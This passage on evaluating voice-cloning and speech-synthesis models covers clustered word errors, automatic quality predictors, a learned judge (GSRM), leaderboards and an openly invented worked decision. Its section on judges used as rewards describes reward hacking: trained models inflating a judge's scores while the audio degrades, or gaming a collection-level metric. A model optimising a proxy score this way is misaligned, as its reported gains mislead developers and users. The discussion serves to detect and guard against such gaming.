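Training fixed 60 words and broke 35. If those 95 changes were independent, the standard error would be √95 ≈ 9.7 words, and the interval around the 0.5-point fall in WER would be 0.12 to 0.88 points.

But a five-word change is usually one event, such as a sentence that broke off early. If we count by sentence, the squared changes add up to 65 × 1 + 6 × 25 = 215, and six of the 500 sentences account for 70% of the variance. The standard error is then about 14.6 words, and the interval becomes −0.07 to 1.07 points, which includes zero.

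Resampling whole sentences, with both models' outputs for each sentence kept together, gives the right answer automatically. If many prompts share a reference speaker, the developer should resample speakers as well. With the same pattern of errors, a test would need about 1,300 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain. The test would still compare only two checkpoints, and another training run with the same settings might give a different result.

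### Predictors, learned judges and distributions

Developers would like to replace listeners with a program, at least for frequent checks. The most common substitutes are networks such as UTMOS that predict listener ratings. Minixhofer and colleagues compared automatic measures with listeners' rankings of 20 voice-cloning systems on four kinds of speech. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with naturalness ratings. WER should correlate negatively, because a lower WER is better.

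| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| SIM, x-vector encoder | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| UTMOSv2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| WER | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 | −0.45 |

UTMOS is somewhat useful on audiobook speech and not useful on the rest. SIM does surprisingly well, but the systems all date from 2022 to 2024, before training on SIM became routine. Their average ratings also varied widely, from 1.98 to 3.41 on a five-point scale, which makes them much easier to rank than a synthesizer and a slightly altered copy of it.

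TTSDS2 compares collections of speech rather than single clips. For each feature, such as F0, it measures how far the distribution in the synthetic speech lies from that in real speech (W_real) and from the nearest of several kinds of noise (W_noise). The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The score is

$$100\times\frac{W_{\text{noise}}}{W_{\text{real}}+W_{\text{noise}}}$$

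It then averages the features into four factors (general, speaker, prosody and intelligibility) and averages the factors. Between 50 and 100 samples are enough.

Averaging makes the total score insensitive to flattened pitch. Suppose F0 has a standard deviation of 3.5 semitones in real speech, and the standard deviation in the model's speech falls from 3.3 to 2.5 during training. For normal distributions with equal means, the distance is the difference in standard deviation, so W_real grows from 0.2 to 1.0. If W_noise is 20, the F0 score drops from 99.0 to 95.2. F0 is one of four prosody features, and prosody is one of four factors, so the total drops by only about 0.24. Developers should therefore look at the F0 and speaking-rate scores separately. Even those scores can't show whether the pitch moves in the right places, and Minixhofer and colleagues state that the measure can't replace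 listeners.

To make training data for their judge, GSRM, Shen and colleagues aligned each recording with its transcript and measured the pitch, loudness and duration of every vowel. GPT-4o turned these measurements into a written log of strengths and faults, then into an explanation of the scores that human raters had given. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio language model, to produce the log, explanation and scores from the recording alone. At test time, GSRM averages the scores from 16 attempts.

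| Judge | Correlation, familiar system | Correlation, new system |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOSv2 (mean) | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, listening to the audio | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| GSRM | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The paper's upper bound, shown in the last row, is too low. It comes from comparing two half-size panels, while GSRM's scores are compared with the whole panel's average, which is more reliable. If raters' errors are independent, a correlation of 0.53 between halves means a perfect judge could reach about 0.83. GSRM nearly matches people by the paper's bound and is far better than the older predictors, but it is still well below 0.83.

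GSRM's correlation on the new system fell by more than 0.12 when the team left pitch out of the training explanations, so GSRM probably reacts to a loss of pitch movement that a speech recognizer would ignore.

### When the judge becomes the reward

Shen and colleagues also used GSRM as a reward for a conversational speech model, with 9,200 prompts. Raters found the trained model more natural on 82% of test prompts and the original on 12%. They also preferred its pacing, by 60% to 10%, and its intonation, by 66% to 16%. This is strong evidence that training with a learned judge can improve qualities that WER and SIM don't measure. Some of the gain may come from better wording, because the reward also covered what the model said. A cloning system reads a fixed text, so it couldn't improve in that way. The comparison covers only one trained model, so it doesn't show how long training could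 continue before the judge's scores diverged from listeners' ratings.

Once a judge's score is used as a reward, it no longer counts as independent evidence. Chen, Su and colleagues' gains on UTMOS22 shrank on a held-out predictor, and Asonitis and colleagues' training on SCOREQ ruined the audio. Similarly, a judge that gives high scores to lively pitch could train a model to use it for every text, including a death notice.

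TTSDS2 is hard to use as a reward because it scores a whole collection of speech samples, while GRPO needs a score for each rollout. A developer could estimate how much each rollout improves the collection's score, but the policy could then raise its reward by producing the right overall mixture of flat and lively readings, even if it assigned them to the wrong sentences. Whatever goes into the reward, the final comparison needs a different evaluation, ideally by human listeners.

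### Public leaderboards

Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) appeared on September 30 and focuses on open models, multiple languages and voice cloning. The value of a high rank on any leaderboard depends on the scores behind it, so before citing a rank, a developer should check whether the leaderboard's recognizer or speaker encoder also supplied the training reward.

tts-bench, a smaller community project, publishes UTMOS, WER and SIM for each model, though its maintainers treat blind votes as the ground truth. Those three scores would mostly miss flat pitch, moderate slowing and outputs that run on without adding words. A copied room echo can even raise SIM, although UTMOS may take something off for noise.

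Leaderboards based on votes do better on some of these. On TTS Arena, a visitor types a line, hears two anonymous models read it and picks the one that sounds more human. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* works similarly, with prompts for uses such as customer service, and asks voters to hear at least three seconds of each clip. Voters can mark down flat or sluggish speech, but monotony is hard to notice in a single line, and someone who stops after three seconds will miss a bad ending. If the two models use different voices, votes also depend on which voice people like. Neither leaderboard tests whether a cloned voice keeps its speaker's pace. A leaderboard therefore can't replace comparing a model with its earlier version.

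### A worked decision

The model and all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer trained a voice-cloning model with word error rate (WER) and speaker similarity (SIM) as rewards, chose a checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance, and then opened a test set of 500 prompts.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, training recognizer (%) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
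| WER, held-out recognizer (%) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| SIM, training encoder | 0.740 | 0.772 | 0.750 |
| SIM, held-out encoder | 0.700 | 0.721 | 0.725 |
| F0 range, 10th to 90th percentile (semitones) | 8.1 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Articulation rate (syllables per second) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Both scores improved on held-out scorers, but the F0 range fell by 22% and the articulation rate by 9%, moving both further from the real recordings. Reporting only the scores would have made the training look successful. The same decreases would have been improvements if real speakers had averaged 6.3 semitones and 4.2 syllables per second.

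The developer had decided to accept the model only if the interval for each listening question stayed above 45%. Sixty listeners then cast 300 votes per question. Each question used 60 items, which were single sentences for the first two questions and passages with context for the third.

| Question | Votes for the trained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More like a person talking | 53% | 46% to 60% |
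| More like the target speaker | 57% | 50% to 64% |
| Delivery better suited to the passage | 39% | 32% to 46% |

The developer should reject the model. Listeners may have heard its voice as closer to the target speaker's, but they clearly preferred the original model's delivery when they heard more than one sentence. The trained model makes only one fewer error per 200 words, and if the errors cluster as in the earlier example, the real gain may be zero. Someone building station announcements might reasonably have cared less about delivery, but would have needed to write that into the rule before listeners voted.

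The next run could use a stronger KL penalty and a length target based on the reference speaker's speech rate. Its checkpoint should go through the same steps on new prompts, because the developer has already seen the results on this test set.
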